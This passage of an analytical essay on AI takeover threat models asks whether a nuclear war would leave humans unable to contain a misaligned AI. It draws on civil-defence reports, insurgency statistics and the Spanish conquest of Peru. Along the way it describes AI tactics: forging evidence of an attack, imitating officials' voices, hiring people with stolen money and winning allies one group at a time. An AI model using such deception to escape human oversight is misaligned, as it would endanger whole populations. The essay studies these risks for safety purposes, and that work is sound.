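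It would also be hard to keep the war this small. Scientific American's *Civilian Casualties from Counterforce Attacks* argues that a large strike on nuclear forces would kill so many civilians that the victim could hardly tell it from a deliberate attack on the population. Philippe adds that the United States keeps its silo missiles ready to launch within minutes of detecting an attack. If a false alarm led it to fire them, he expects the other side would almost certainly retaliate against industry and people as well as military targets. An AI that forged evidence of an attack would create such a false alarm, and could easily start a much larger war than it wanted.

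### Losing the command centres

Some command centres are among the silos, and the Office of Technology Assessment judged that hitting those too would make no significant difference to civilians. But national leaders mostly work in capital cities, so trying to kill them would add the casualties of at least one large city to those from the attack on the silos.

Governments have prepared for the loss of their leaders. In the United States, the presidency passes by law to the vice president, then to the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate and the members of the cabinet. One cabinet member stays away when the others gather for the State of the Union address. The government also has bunkers inside mountains in Pennsylvania and Colorado, and aircraft that can serve as command posts. Each new British prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the country's missile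 submarines, to be opened if the government has been destroyed.

These arrangements are meant above all to ensure that someone can still order a nuclear attack, because an enemy who believes this has less reason to strike first. But a cabinet member who survives in a bunker with full legal authority and a secure line to the bombers may still have no way to reach the engineers who could say where the AI is running. The Office of Technology Assessment expected national officials to reach shelters more successfully than state and local ones. After a general war, however, county officials would be more useful for containing an AI, because they are the most likely to know their county's data centres and police.

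The succession could also go wrong. Several people might claim to be president, or the right person might be alive and out of contact. Codes protect orders to launch nuclear weapons, but a police chief who gets a call from an unfamiliar voice claiming to be the new president has no such check. An AI that can imitate voices, as U3 does in Clymer's story, could pose as the successor or spread doubt about the real one. The 1979 report notes that a few additional weapons could destroy the new centres of government as well, so the first replacement may not last long.

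#### Submarines, soldiers and police

Missile submarines at sea are the part of a state's forces most likely to survive. Philippe notes that their stealth protects them much better than silos protect land-based missiles. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China all have such submarines. Any one of them could destroy a data centre at a known address, but it would also kill everyone nearby. The crew would need an order they trusted, and would have to believe that the data centre mattered more than the enemy who had just attacked their country. A submarine could carry out only one of the eight tasks of containment, the use of force.

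Ordinary soldiers and police are more useful for opposing a misaligned AI, and a strike on missiles and command centres would leave most of them alive. American police forces answer mainly to cities and counties, and National Guard units normally answer to state governors. A sheriff who learned that a local data centre was running a dangerous AI could send deputies there without a president's order. But the sheriff would get no warning if it had to come from an intelligence agency that no longer existed.

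Countries differ in how well their local authorities could manage alone. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that the United States might be better able to decentralise, and that the Soviet system was better adapted to emergencies. Soviet citizens would expect instructions from the government, which could save many lives if they were good and came in time, but some people might receive fatal doses of radiation while they waited. Local commanders in a centralised state might likewise wait for permission to act against an AI. If so, a decapitation strike would damage containment more in Russia or China than in the United States, even if it killed the same number of leaders.

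### Government after a general war

If the attackers also hit cities, local government would no longer be a reliable substitute. In the 1979 report's general war scenario, the attack damages about 250 American cities. In the first days, most of the agencies responsible for finding out what has happened are not functioning, and it is doubtful that any national centre survives to track the fallout.

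Later, the problems would be mostly organisational. The Office of Technology Assessment expected some law and order in places where many people had survived, but thought the highways between them might become unsafe. The government would probably be too weak to pay people in ration cards. Martial law might be "controlled in theory but decentralized in practice", or the country might break up into regions that fought each other. A surviving government would also struggle to survey the country's remaining factories and supplies, because people would fear that it would take anything they declared.

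Officials who cannot find out which factories still work would struggle to contain a hidden AI, because they would have little chance of finding the computers it runs on. Anyone who kept a data centre running on stored fuel would have the same reason to keep it secret as a farmer with a full barn.

A government could also be weaker a year after the war than a week after it. At first, survivors would rely on peacetime stocks and habits. If they did not restore production before the stocks ran out, the economy would shrink further each year, perhaps to the level of the Middle Ages. The 1979 report does not predict whether they would succeed. Premise 2 is plausible for such a war, but the decline would also deprive an AI that depended on human industry of the supplies it needed.

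### Germany and Japan in 1944 and 1945

Administrations have kept working under very heavy bombing. German arms production rose until the summer of 1944 despite more than two years of large British raids on cities, and officials kept issuing ration cards and finding rooms for families who had lost their homes. Production collapsed in the following months, as bombers wrecked the railways and fuel plants and Allied armies closed in. The chain of command lasted longer than the economy. When Hitler killed himself, his chosen successor, Admiral Karl Dönitz, took over, and most German forces obeyed the order to surrender a week later.

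Japan's government survived even worse destruction. By August 1945 American bombers had burned large parts of more than sixty Japanese cities and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs, but the cabinet was still meeting. The emperor recorded a broadcast announcing surrender, which a group of officers tried and failed to stop. Millions of soldiers then laid down their arms, many in places no Allied army had reached.

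These cases suggest that a government can keep working after its cities are in ruins. But the bombing took months or years, which gave officials time to move offices and replace the dead. Missiles could do comparable damage in an afternoon. The national leaders in Berlin and Tokyo also lived through most of the bombing, whereas a decapitation strike would target a country's leaders first. And help could reach a bombed city from places that were still intact. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that substantial help would come after an attack on 250 cities until people believed that the attack was over and the fallout had faded.

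Germany and Japan are therefore good evidence that towns and provinces would keep functioning after a strike on missile fields and command centres, but much weaker evidence about what would happen after a general war.

### Countries outside the war

Most governments would not be targets in a war between two or three great powers. They would keep their ministries, armies and police, at least until hunger or the loss of trade weakened them. Xia and colleagues find that Australia would have far more food than most countries even after the largest war they model, and that New Zealand would also suffer less than others. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply during a nuclear winter catastrophe* examines how New Zealand could feed itself if all its trade stopped, including trade with Australia.

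A country that can feed its population may still be unable to contain an AI. New Zealand has no combat jets and very few of the world's large data centres. Australia has a modern air force and a sizeable data centre industry, but it is a close ally of the United States and hosts an important joint intelligence base at Pine Gap, so an enemy of the United States might attack it. India and Brazil have large armed forces and data centres, and either could stay out of a war between the United States and China. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's advanced chips, are much closer to the likely fighting.

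Any of these countries could shut down machines on its own territory. If the AI rents data centres in a dozen countries, including the two belligerents in the opening scenario, the other ten governments could still do so. That would be a serious loss for the AI, and the argument about a crippling war tends to leave it out. But the largest AI data centres are mostly in the United States and China. A war between those two would damage the governments best placed to shut down the most important machines, and a government such as Brazil's would have no lawful or easy way to shut down a data centre in Virginia.

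Neutral governments might also be the first to discover that someone had forged the evidence that started the war, because their intelligence services would be intact and under less pressure to blame an enemy. But a neutral country worried about refugees and food might decide to protect only itself, and the 1979 report says that the outside world could help the survivors or put them in further danger.

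### When war makes a government stronger

War often gives governments powers they lack in peacetime. During the First World War, the US government took over the railways and then the telephone and telegraph networks. In 1940 the British Parliament let ministers require people to place themselves and their property at the state's disposal. The US Communications Act of 1934 allows a president who has proclaimed a state or threat of war to close or take control of wire communication facilities. The National Academies list curtailed civil liberties among the possible effects of a nuclear war. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the Soviet government to respond to a limited strike by tightening its control of the economy.

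Emergency powers could remove the legal obstacle that Colgan and colleagues describe, the lack of a quick and lawful way to force a shutdown when the operators refuse. Whether this outweighs the damage from the war depends on how many orders officials can still carry out, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose that before a war, officials can obtain a valid order against a reluctant operator in 30% of cases and carry out 90% of those orders, so they succeed in 27% of cases. After a strike on missile fields, emergency powers let them obtain an order in 90% of cases, but disruption means they can carry out only 60% of those orders. They now succeed in 54% of cases, twice as often as before. After a general war, they have the same legal powers but can carry out only 10% of their orders, so they succeed in 9% of cases.

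If war multiplies the government's power to compel by a factor g, and a share s of its ability to enforce orders survives, the government gains when g × s is greater than 1. In the example g is 3, so the government gains if it keeps more than a third of its ability to enforce orders. The loss h in the formula for R, the human position relative to the AI's, is then negative, so R rises even if the war does the AI no harm.

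The gain is smaller where the state was already powerful. China's government can order a company to shut down a system in peacetime without much fear of the courts, so its g is close to 1 and almost any damage is a net loss. The gain also depends on how much warning a government has. If a crisis builds over weeks, it can mobilise and take control of networks before the attack. If the attack comes without warning, it has to do this afterwards with the officials and telephone lines it has left.

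Even a government with large wartime powers may do nothing to contain the AI, because it will use those powers to fight the war. Enemy governments are also unlikely to share evidence about a rogue system with each other. Armed forces need computing power for intelligence and planning. If they took over a data centre, they would probably guard it and give it priority for fuel, which would also protect and power an AI running there unnoticed. Military control therefore helps containment when officers know that the AI is there and want it stopped. If they do not know about it, or have come to depend on it, their soldiers would keep local police out of the data centre.

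## Armed resistance by people who have lost their government

If a war destroys both a government and most of its forces, the survivors have to organise any opposition to an AI themselves. Premise 4 is that they could not stop the AI, or would not try. Many probably would try, since people have often fought an occupier after their own government had fallen. Such campaigns are called insurgencies, in which irregular fighters keep up a long armed struggle against whoever holds power. It is less clear that they could succeed against an AI, because they would have to disable machines rather than persuade a foreign army to go home.

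### Iraq in 2003

American troops captured Baghdad in April 2003, and Paul Bremer arrived on 12 May to head the occupation government, the Coalition Provisional Authority. On 16 May he barred senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs. On 23 May the Authority dissolved Iraq's defence ministry, army, navy, air force and intelligence service, along with the Republican Guard and Saddam Hussein's bodyguards (Coalition Provisional Authority, 2003). Within six months an insurgency had become established.

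Estimates of how many people the order dismissed differ, partly because some include the police. Pfiffner (2010), in *US Blunders in Iraq*, counts 385,000 people in the armed forces, 50,000 in presidential security units and 285,000 in the Interior Ministry, which ran the police. But the Iraq Inquiry, the official British investigation of the war, notes that the order dissolved neither the ministry nor the police. Without the ministry, Pfiffner's total is 435,000. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported at the time that the armed forces and state paramilitary groups had about 400,000 members.

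Pfiffner argues that the order disbanding the Iraqi army fuelled the insurgency by leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men humiliated and unpaid, many of them armed. Before the invasion, American aircraft had dropped leaflets promising a place in the new army to soldiers who refused to fight. By mid-May, 137,000 people had registered to return. Many officers felt that the Americans had broken their word by issuing the order.

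Bremer defended his order dissolving the army by saying the army no longer existed. RAND's *Occupying Iraq* (Dobbins, Jones and colleagues, 2009) accepts that the soldiers had deserted en masse and that looters had wrecked most of their bases. It faults the order mainly for failing to provide for the men's pay or their return to civilian life. The order promised a termination payment, according to the Iraq Inquiry, which Dawn put at about a month's salary. But the occupation government took another two months to start paying regular stipends to former career soldiers. RAND's Arroyo Center, which does research for the US Army, blames an earlier failure. It says American troops were unprepared to respond quickly to the looting and unrest that followed the invasion, and that this let the insurgency take root.

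All of these causes probably contributed, and nobody can say what would have happened if Bremer had kept the army. The dispute matters for the argument about AI. If lost pay and humiliation drove most of the fighting, an AI that stayed out of sight and dismissed nobody might provoke much less fighting. If disorder was the main cause, a war between great powers would create plenty of it whatever the AI did.

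Iraq is strong evidence that people will fight without a government to lead them, but the Iraqis had advantages that survivors of a nuclear war might lack. The invasion had done relatively little damage to the country's power stations and water systems, and foreign fighters could cross the border from Syria. The Iraqis also knew whom they were fighting, while survivors of a nuclear war might not know about the AI.

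### Why insurgencies are hard to end and hard to win

The German and Japanese armies surrendered in 1945 on their governments' orders, but nobody could have given such an order to the insurgents in Iraq, where a truce with one group did not bind the others. RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) says that at least ten nationalist groups fought there at various times, besides al Qaeda in Iraq, which was itself divided.

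Weapons and skills were also widespread. In Anbar, a large province west of Baghdad, insurgents had an almost unlimited supply of munitions from bunkers and caches in the countryside. Many insurgents had been soldiers and needed little training. The United States has far more guns in private hands than Iraq had, and a strike on its missile fields would leave most American soldiers and veterans alive.

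A defeated insurgency may start again. The Real Irish Republican Army formed after other Irish republicans had made peace in 1998, and the Shining Path guerrillas in Peru re-emerged after their defeat. Connable and Libicki compared 89 insurgencies and found that the median lasted ten years.

But loosely organised fighters are also less likely to win. In the comparison, insurgencies with a single hierarchy did better than fragmented networks, and insurgencies rarely succeeded in urbanised, middle-income countries. The groups in Anbar could ambush patrols for years, but Connable and Libicki argue that they could not have grown into a conventional army.

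Of the 89 insurgencies, the insurgents won 26 and the governments won 28. Another 19 had mixed outcomes, and 16 were still going on or had no clear result. So insurgents won nearly half of the wars that either side won, but less than a third of the total. Outside help made a large difference:

| Insurgents' support from a foreign state | Their record in wars that either side won |
|---|---|
| They had a state sponsor | About two wins for each loss |
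| They had a sponsor but lost it | About one win for every four losses |
| They never had one | 3 wins and 18 losses |

The Greek civil war shows how quickly losing a sponsor can hurt an insurgency. Communist insurgents rested, trained and collected supplies in Yugoslavia. By 1949 the Greek army had improved and the insurgents had made the mistake of trying to hold ground against it, but they could still retreat across the border. Yugoslavia closed the border that July, and the war ended later that year.

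These are correlations, as Connable and Libicki stress, and a foreign government may prefer to back rebels who already look likely to win. Still, 3 wins in 21 is a poor record. If people who have lost their own government usually need another government's help to win, armed resistance is only a partial substitute for a state. A war that spared most countries would leave some possible sponsors. Mexico, for instance, could shelter American fighters and send them supplies, if its leaders knew about the AI and were willing to risk drawing its attention.

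The record of past insurgencies may understate or overstate how well fighters would do against an AI. Insurgents usually want to overthrow a government or break away from it, which is much harder than disabling a data center. On the other hand, they often win because the stronger side decides the war is not worth continuing. France left Algeria even though it had at least ten times as many troops there as the rebels had fighters. An AI has no voters who are tired of the war and no home country to return to. It might negotiate, or abandon one site for another, but fighters could not count on it to give up.

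### How many guards an AI would need

Military planners have a rule of thumb that an occupier needs about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. They usually trace it to Quinlivan (1995), in *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, who argued that the size of the population matters more than the number of guerrillas. Fighters hide among other people and get food and information from them, so the occupier has to protect and watch everyone. At 20 per 1,000, controlling 10 million people would take 200,000 personnel:

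10,000,000 × 20 / 1,000 = 200,000.

The cases that Quinlivan collected vary widely:

| Case | Personnel per 1,000 inhabitants | The same ratio for 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Malaya, 1952 | About 20 | 200,000 |
| Northern Ireland, for over 25 years | About 20 | 200,000 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 66,000 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | 5.7 | 57,000 |
| American zone of Germany, after 1945 | 2.2 | 22,000 |
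| Ordinary policing in the United States | 2.3 | 23,000 |

Quinlivan calls the cases "suggestive rather than definitive", and he thinks sufficient numbers are necessary for success but do not guarantee it. France failed to stabilise Algeria even with more than 20 per 1,000 people. Connable and Libicki cite a later study by John McGrath, who found that about 13 per 1,000 had been enough in past campaigns, or about 130,000 for a population of 10 million.

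In occupied Germany, where the government had surrendered and organised resistance had ended, the Americans needed about a tenth of the force per head of population that the British used in Malaya. The two cases differed in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that people are harder to control when no government has surrendered on their behalf, as might happen after a decapitation strike.

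An AI that wanted to govern a large country would need an enormous force. If 250 million Americans survived a strike on missile fields, the usual rule of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 people would require five million of them, or robots able to replace them. An AI that depended on rented data centres could not produce that many robots quickly.

But an AI may not want to govern anyone. If it only wants to keep its machines running, the number of guards it needs depends on the number of sites, not on how many people live around them. Guarding 20 data centres with 500 guards each would take 10,000 guards, a twentieth of what the rule implies for 10 million people. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* supports part of this reasoning, finding that strategies for protecting and controlling a population need more troops per head of population than strategies aimed at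 the enemy's fighters.

The data centres also depend on things outside their fences. If each gets its electricity through a separate 100-kilometre power line, and the AI posts ten guards per kilometre, that adds 20,000 guards and triples the total. If the AI also needs fuel deliveries, repair crews and the towns where the crews live, it has to keep order over a much wider area, and the usual rule becomes relevant again. So an AI that needs very little from people could ignore most of them, but one that still depends on a human economy would have to do at least some governing.

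The occupation of Iraq guarded buildings badly, even though that sounds easier than controlling a country. In March 2004, nearly 74,000 of the 205,700 people officially counted as Iraqi security forces belonged to a service that guarded facilities. Connable and Libicki write that these guards often did less than a poorly paid night watchman would. Many did not turn up for work, and some took money from insurgents or criminals. An AI without enough robots would have to hire human guards and face the same problem. Its best prospects might be guards who depended on it for food, though people with no other employer could also decide to take over the building.

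### What fighters could do to an AI's machines

Guerrillas can normally choose where to fight, because they can move while the other side has to defend towns and roads. This advantage could be larger against an AI. A big data centre cannot be moved or hidden from people who live nearby, and neither can its substations and power lines. Some survivors would have built or worked in these facilities. A secret site, or a few rented machines in an ordinary office block, would be much harder to find.

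Attacks on electricity grids have usually caused temporary damage. By October 2003 the occupation government had raised Iraq's power output above its prewar level. Over the following months output fell slightly below the prewar level, which Dobbins and colleagues attribute to the grid's age and to insurgent attacks. The occupiers committed more than $5 billion to increasing output, but had to spend some of it replacing what the insurgents damaged. The attacks made electricity scarcer and more expensive but did not shut down the national grid.

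Repair times vary widely. In April 2013 attackers disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The operator rerouted electricity so that few customers noticed, but took about a month to finish the repairs. In December 2022 an attack on two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, cut off about 45,000 customers, and the utility restored power in about four days. Both utilities had spare parts, trained crews and police protection, any of which might be missing after a nuclear war.

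A simple calculation shows why repair time matters so much. If fighters cut the power to a data centre on average T days after each repair, and each repair takes d days, the site is without outside power for a share

d / (T + d)

of the time. Suppose that T is 30 days. With repairs of four days, the site is cut off 12% of the time, and its generators could probably cover much of that. With repairs of 27 days, the share is 47%, and with repairs of 90 days it is 75%. A war that scattered repair crews would therefore make every act of sabotage more effective, even if it did not make the fighters any stronger.

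But the AI may have several sites. If it has ten, each with a separate power supply and each cut off 47% of the time, the chance that all ten are off at a given moment is about 0.06%. If repairs take 90 days, the chance rises to nearly 6%. These figures ignore generators and assume that the attacks are independent. A well-coordinated campaign would time its attacks to coincide, but scattered groups would have trouble doing this, so they are more likely to slow the AI down than to stop all its machines at once.

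Stopping the machines doesn't delete the AI either, because its weights remain on their disks. When the electricity returns, anyone who wants the AI back can restart it, or the site may restart it automatically if it is set up to do so. To prevent this, fighters would have to take the building and either hold it or destroy the hardware inside. Destroying the hardware would do the most lasting harm to an AI that couldn't replace it.

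Sabotage could also lose the fighters public support. The power line that feeds a data centre may also feed a hospital and the pumps for a town's water, and families who lose both may not care why somebody cut it. Among the 89 insurgencies, insurgents who used terror broadly won 5 wars and lost 11, while those who kept to limited targets that the population could accept won 14 and lost 8. This suggests that public support might matter a good deal, though cause and effect are again uncertain, since groups that are already losing may turn to broader violence. Even so, a resistance movement would have good reason to attack a data centre directly, or to persuade its staff to switch it off, before cutting power to a whole district.

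### Hunger, drones and distance

People who are starving may not have the strength to fight. In normal times hunger can help an insurgency to recruit, but only if someone has food or money to offer. Pfiffner says that Iraqi soldiers who had lost their pay of $20 were vulnerable to any group that would hire them. Even in ordinary rural wars, some fighters go home for the harvest. In 1943, after more than two years of hunger, fighters in Warsaw's Jewish ghetto held out against German troops for nearly a month with few weapons and little outside help. The Germans killed or deported almost everyone left in the ghetto. So hungry people can fight bravely when they expect to die anyway, but they are much less likely to sustain a campaign for years.

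This objection is strong for a general war followed by failed harvests, but weak for a strike on missile fields and for countries that stayed out of the war.

Drones and surveillance are a more serious problem for fighters everywhere. Armies have traditionally needed local informants to find insurgents, and Connable and Libicki conclude that people's willingness to inform usually reflects how well the government provides security. An AI with access to telephones and cameras could track people without informants. It could also fly thousands of drones at once, and they would not get tired, need pay or refuse orders.

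Evidence from earlier wars is of limited use here. Connable and Libicki doubted that remotely directed strikes could deny insurgents a sanctuary, and pointed to American strikes in Pakistan. But they were writing in 2010, when armed drones were expensive and each needed a human crew. Cheap drones have since helped weaker forces too, as in Ukraine. After a war, the advantage would go to whichever side could still build drones, charge their batteries and keep a communications network running. An AI that had prepared its own factories would be well ahead, but one that had only survived in someone else's data centre might have no drones. If the telephone network collapsed, it would also have little to monitor.

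An AI might also be willing to do things that human governments have avoided. The record of past insurgencies does not clearly support the idea that brutality wins. Democracies won all nine of the wars they fought to a decision, autocracies won 19 of 33, and governments that were democratic only in name won one of eight. But nearly all these governments wanted people left to rule, tax or employ. An AI that needed nobody could kill or drive out everyone within reach of its sites. The insurgency record is therefore a much better guide to how people would fare against an AI that still needs human workers than against a self-sufficient one.

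The AI might also leave most survivors alone. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article by AISafety.info, suggests that an AI might not bother to attack people in remote places, because they would pose no threat unless they started to rebuild civilisation. They could still die later if the AI's industry covered the land or heated the planet. The article is about a superintelligence that already controls the world and has no rival. The claim is plausible for such an AI, since a fishing village in Greenland could hardly interfere with a data centre in Texas.

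Ignoring the survivors is much less plausible for an AI that has just come out of a war holding a few vulnerable sites. Many survivors would live within a day's walk of a power line it needed, and they could do harm long before they rebuilt anything like a modern state. If the AI ignored people further away, they would also have a sanctuary where they could grow food, train and find out what had happened.

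Resistance fighters would have little time to wear the AI down. The AISafety.info article predicts that an AI's industry would double much faster than human economies do. If it doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, roughly the median length of an insurgency, so the fighters would face a stronger enemy each year.

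## Divided survivors and human allies of the AI

People willing to fight an AI may also be willing to fight each other. An AI with a few guarded sites would probably lose to the survivors of a war if they all acted together, but they might never do so. Some might distrust their neighbours more than a machine they had never seen, and others might work for the AI. Premise 4 could then hold even if most survivors wanted the AI gone.

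Sceptics about AI takeover also treat human help as important. In Scientific American, Vermeer lists four things an AI would have to do to wipe out humanity: aim at extinction, gain control of physical systems such as missile launchers or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without people afterwards. His team concluded that an AI would need all four to succeed. An AI that only wanted to rule would not need to aim at extinction, but it would depend even more on persuading people to help.

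### The conquistadors as a precedent

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large territory quickly with a tiny fraction of the territory's resources. He was answering people who thought an AI could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined. His evidence is three conquests from the early sixteenth century.

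| Conqueror | His own troops | What he took | What helped him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–1521 | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the end | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | 80,000 to 200,000 native allies; smallpox |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | The Inca Empire | Native allies; an epidemic and a civil war |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–1513 | Usually about 1,000 | Major ports around the Indian Ocean | Local allies; better ships |

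Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors had somewhat better technology and were better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience meeting and fighting unfamiliar peoples. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he calls military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror presents himself as the leader everyone expects everyone else to follow. He beats one rival at a time, and each victory brings him allies for the next fight.

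An invented example shows how this could work after a war. Suppose that ten towns each have a strength of 10 and an AI has a strength of 20. Together the towns are five times as strong as the AI. But if the AI defeats them one by one and gains half the strength of each, it will have 50 after six victories, while the four remaining towns will have 40 in total. The towns would have to unite before then. The example assumes that beaten towns stay loyal to the AI, which the Spaniards in Peru could not count on.

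### How Pizarro took Peru

The Inca Empire was already divided before Pizarro invaded. It had more than quadrupled in size in under a century, and many of the peoples it had absorbed wanted independence. Around 1528 the emperor, Huayna Capac, died, probably of smallpox that Spanish settlers had brought to the Americas. His chosen heir died too. Two other sons, Huáscar and Atahualpa, then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa's generals won in 1532 by capturing Huáscar outside Cusco, the capital.

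Pizarro reached the town of Cajamarca that November with 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. Scholars put the empire's population at 12 to 16 million, so there was one Spaniard for every 70,000 to 95,000 people. The planners' rule of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants would have required at least 240,000.

Atahualpa was camped nearby with his army. He accepted an invitation to meet in the town and came with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards opened fire from hiding, charged on horseback, killed at least 2,000 people and took him prisoner. None of Pizarro's soldiers died. The army outside the town, which could have overwhelmed the Spaniards, did not attack.

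Pizarro gave orders through his prisoner, Atahualpa, for eight months. Atahualpa had Huáscar killed and raised an enormous ransom in gold and silver, but the Spaniards executed him. They crowned one of his brothers, who soon died, and then another, Manco Inca. By the time the Spaniards took Cusco in November 1533, they had a large native army with them, more than 40,000 by one estimate. The Huanca had joined them for revenge on the Incas, the Chachapoya for independence, and the Cañari because Atahualpa had devastated their lands during the civil war.

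Manco sided with the Spaniards to strengthen himself against Atahualpa's remaining followers, but the Spaniards humiliated and imprisoned him. In 1536 he escaped and besieged Cusco with an army of 100,000 to 200,000 by most accounts, though some give figures as low as 40,000. The city's defenders were 190 Spaniards and several thousand native auxiliaries. When the Spaniards were close to defeat, a relative and rival of Manco's worked out how they could recapture the fortress above the city. Manco gave up the siege after ten months, with his army's morale low and more Spaniards arriving from Chile.

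Manco withdrew to the mountains and founded a small state at Vilcabamba, which the Spaniards did not conquer until 1572, forty years after Cajamarca. In the meantime, the Spaniards fought one another, and followers of a rival conquistador murdered Pizarro in 1541. Manco took in some men from the same faction, and they murdered him too.

Most of the people who fought for Spain in Peru were Andeans with their own reasons. An AI would not need to win over a whole population if it could find allies like the Cañari, who sided with Spain against the Inca. The Inca also showed that a conquered people can fight on long after losing an emperor, a capital and most of an empire.

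### Where the comparison breaks down

The fiercest dispute about the precedent concerns disease. In the discussion under the AI Impacts essay, Matthew Barnett argued that epidemics, rather than technology or cunning, brought down both American empires. He pointed out that Europeans could not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo replied that Afonso had won without help from disease, and that an empire with 90% fewer people would still have outnumbered Pizarro's men thousands of times over. He added that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption, but withdrew this caveat after reading three histories of the conquests.

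The caveat hardly matters for the argument about a crippling war, since the war would cause the chaos. A bigger difficulty is that smallpox killed Incas in huge numbers and left the Spaniards almost untouched, whereas a nuclear war would harm the AI as well. Smallpox is much more like the engineered pandemic in the story by Wasil and colleagues.

The technological gap may also have been wider than Kokotajlo suggests. A military historian quoted in the discussion says the military technology of native American armies was thousands of years behind that of Europe and Asia, because they lacked horses, metal weapons and guns. Kokotajlo accepts that technology mattered a great deal, but says that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, and that the Spanish force was nearly annihilated several times. An AI would have a comparable advantage over survivors with rifles only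 if it had its own drone factories.

The conquistadors lived off the land they took, eating what local farmers grew and raiding the surrounding country for supplies during the siege of Cusco. Captured farmland would not keep an AI running. It needs constant electricity and eventually new chips, and it would have to get them from industries that the war might have wrecked.

The conquistadors also had a state behind them. The Spanish crown had licensed Pizarro's expedition, and within about three years of Cajamarca more than 3,000 Spanish soldiers were in Peru. Kokotajlo concedes that claiming to represent a great power may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. He suggests that an AI could make a similar claim by telling people that any other AI they built would give them the same advice. That might persuade a government choosing between AI systems, but people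 in a town short of food would want to know whether help was coming, and an AI cut off from its other copies could only bluff.

Perhaps the most important difference is that both American empires were working states when the Spaniards took them over. As people discussing Kokotajlo's talk pointed out, the Spaniards did not speak the local languages at first. They ruled through local elites and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. One reader of the essay suggested that the Incas lost because they sought open battles, as an empire would, when they should have acted like "a recalcitrant province".

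Peoples without an emperor were harder to conquer. Cortés took the Aztec capital about two years after he landed. But farther north, Spain fought the scattered peoples it called Chichimecas from about 1550 to 1590, and ended the war partly by giving them food and clothing. In southern Chile the Mapuche, who had no single ruler, drove the Spaniards out of most of their territory after 1598 and stayed independent until the nineteenth century. Distance and terrain also helped them, so the lack of a ruler can't be the whole explanation. But survivors of a general war would be more like the Mapuche than the Incas at Cajamarca, because they would have no leader whose capture could keep the rest from resisting.

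### Surrender needs someone to order it

The Existential Risk Observatory, which cited the Dutch surrender of 1940 in arguing against RAND, also argues that an AI in control could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. How an AI might win control therefore matters a great deal, and the Dutch case is less encouraging for an AI seeking control than it first appears.

The Dutch surrender depended on institutions that were still working. The queen and her ministers had left for London the day before the bombing of Rotterdam, but they had given the commander-in-chief, General Henri Winkelman, authority to decide. When the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht as well, he surrendered, and his troops obeyed. He excluded the province of Zeeland from the surrender, and soldiers there fought on for several days.

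In the Netherlands, the Germans took over a functioning administration. Most Dutch officials stayed in their posts, the population registers stayed accurate, and the police continued to take orders. Dutch police helped to round up Jewish families for deportation, and the Germans murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the country. Most of the officials and policemen were doing their jobs under new superiors, and few had come to support the Nazi cause.

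A war that destroyed governments would deprive an AI of both advantages. Nobody would have the authority to surrender for the whole country, and the officials who would have carried out the victor's orders would be dead, out of contact or looking for food. The AI would have to make each town submit separately, and any town that submitted could later decide on its own to resist. The Observatory's example therefore counts against the idea that destroying the state first would make control easier.

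Still, the loss of leaders can leave a gap for a conqueror to fill. The Spaniards executed Atahualpa and put their own candidates on the throne because many people would still obey an emperor. If a strike killed a country's leaders but spared its soldiers, police and tax offices, thousands of people would be waiting for instructions. An AI posing as a surviving minister might give them. It would be better placed than Pizarro, whose chosen emperor eventually rebelled, but a real surviving minister could expose it.

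After a general war, far fewer people would be waiting for orders or able to receive them. So an AI that wanted obedience would gain most from a war that removed a country's leaders and little else, while one that only wanted to avoid interference might prefer more disorder, as long as it kept its electricity supply.

### What an AI could offer people after a collapse

The Observatory suggests that an AI could break into banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people. That could work in countries outside the war, or after a strike on missile fields if money kept its value. The people it hired might never learn who was paying them, since many people already work for companies whose owners they have never met. After a general war, stolen bank balances would buy very little, so the AI would have to offer things people could use.

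| What people need | How an AI might help provide it | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Earn or steal money and send it electronically | The money becomes worthless if banks or the currency collapse |
| Food | Find stores, plan rations and organise deliveries | It has no farms, so somebody else has to hand over the food |
| Medicine | Diagnose patients and advise on injuries, infections and radiation sickness | It cannot supply antibiotics without a factory or a stockpile |
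| Order | Direct patrols, keep records and settle disputes | Armed people have to accept its decisions |
| Advantage over a rival | Gather intelligence, plan attacks and control drones | The rival gains a reason to attack the AI |

The AI could most easily offer knowledge. A town with no doctor and one working radio might be very grateful for advice on how to treat a burn or purify water. If the data centre's generators produced spare power, the AI could also offer to run a clinic's refrigerators, but this would use up fuel that it needed itself.

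Help against a rival could be worth more than any of this. Two regional governments might fight over a fuel depot after the capital has gone. If one of them controls a data centre, its officers could ask the AI there to plan the campaign. If the plans work, the officers would rely on them more and give the data centre more fuel and guards. The AI Impacts essay describes conflicts like this, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers somehow end up ruling. The winning side could help the AI without thinking of it as an ally, because they could regard it as their best piece of equipment until they tried to switch it off.

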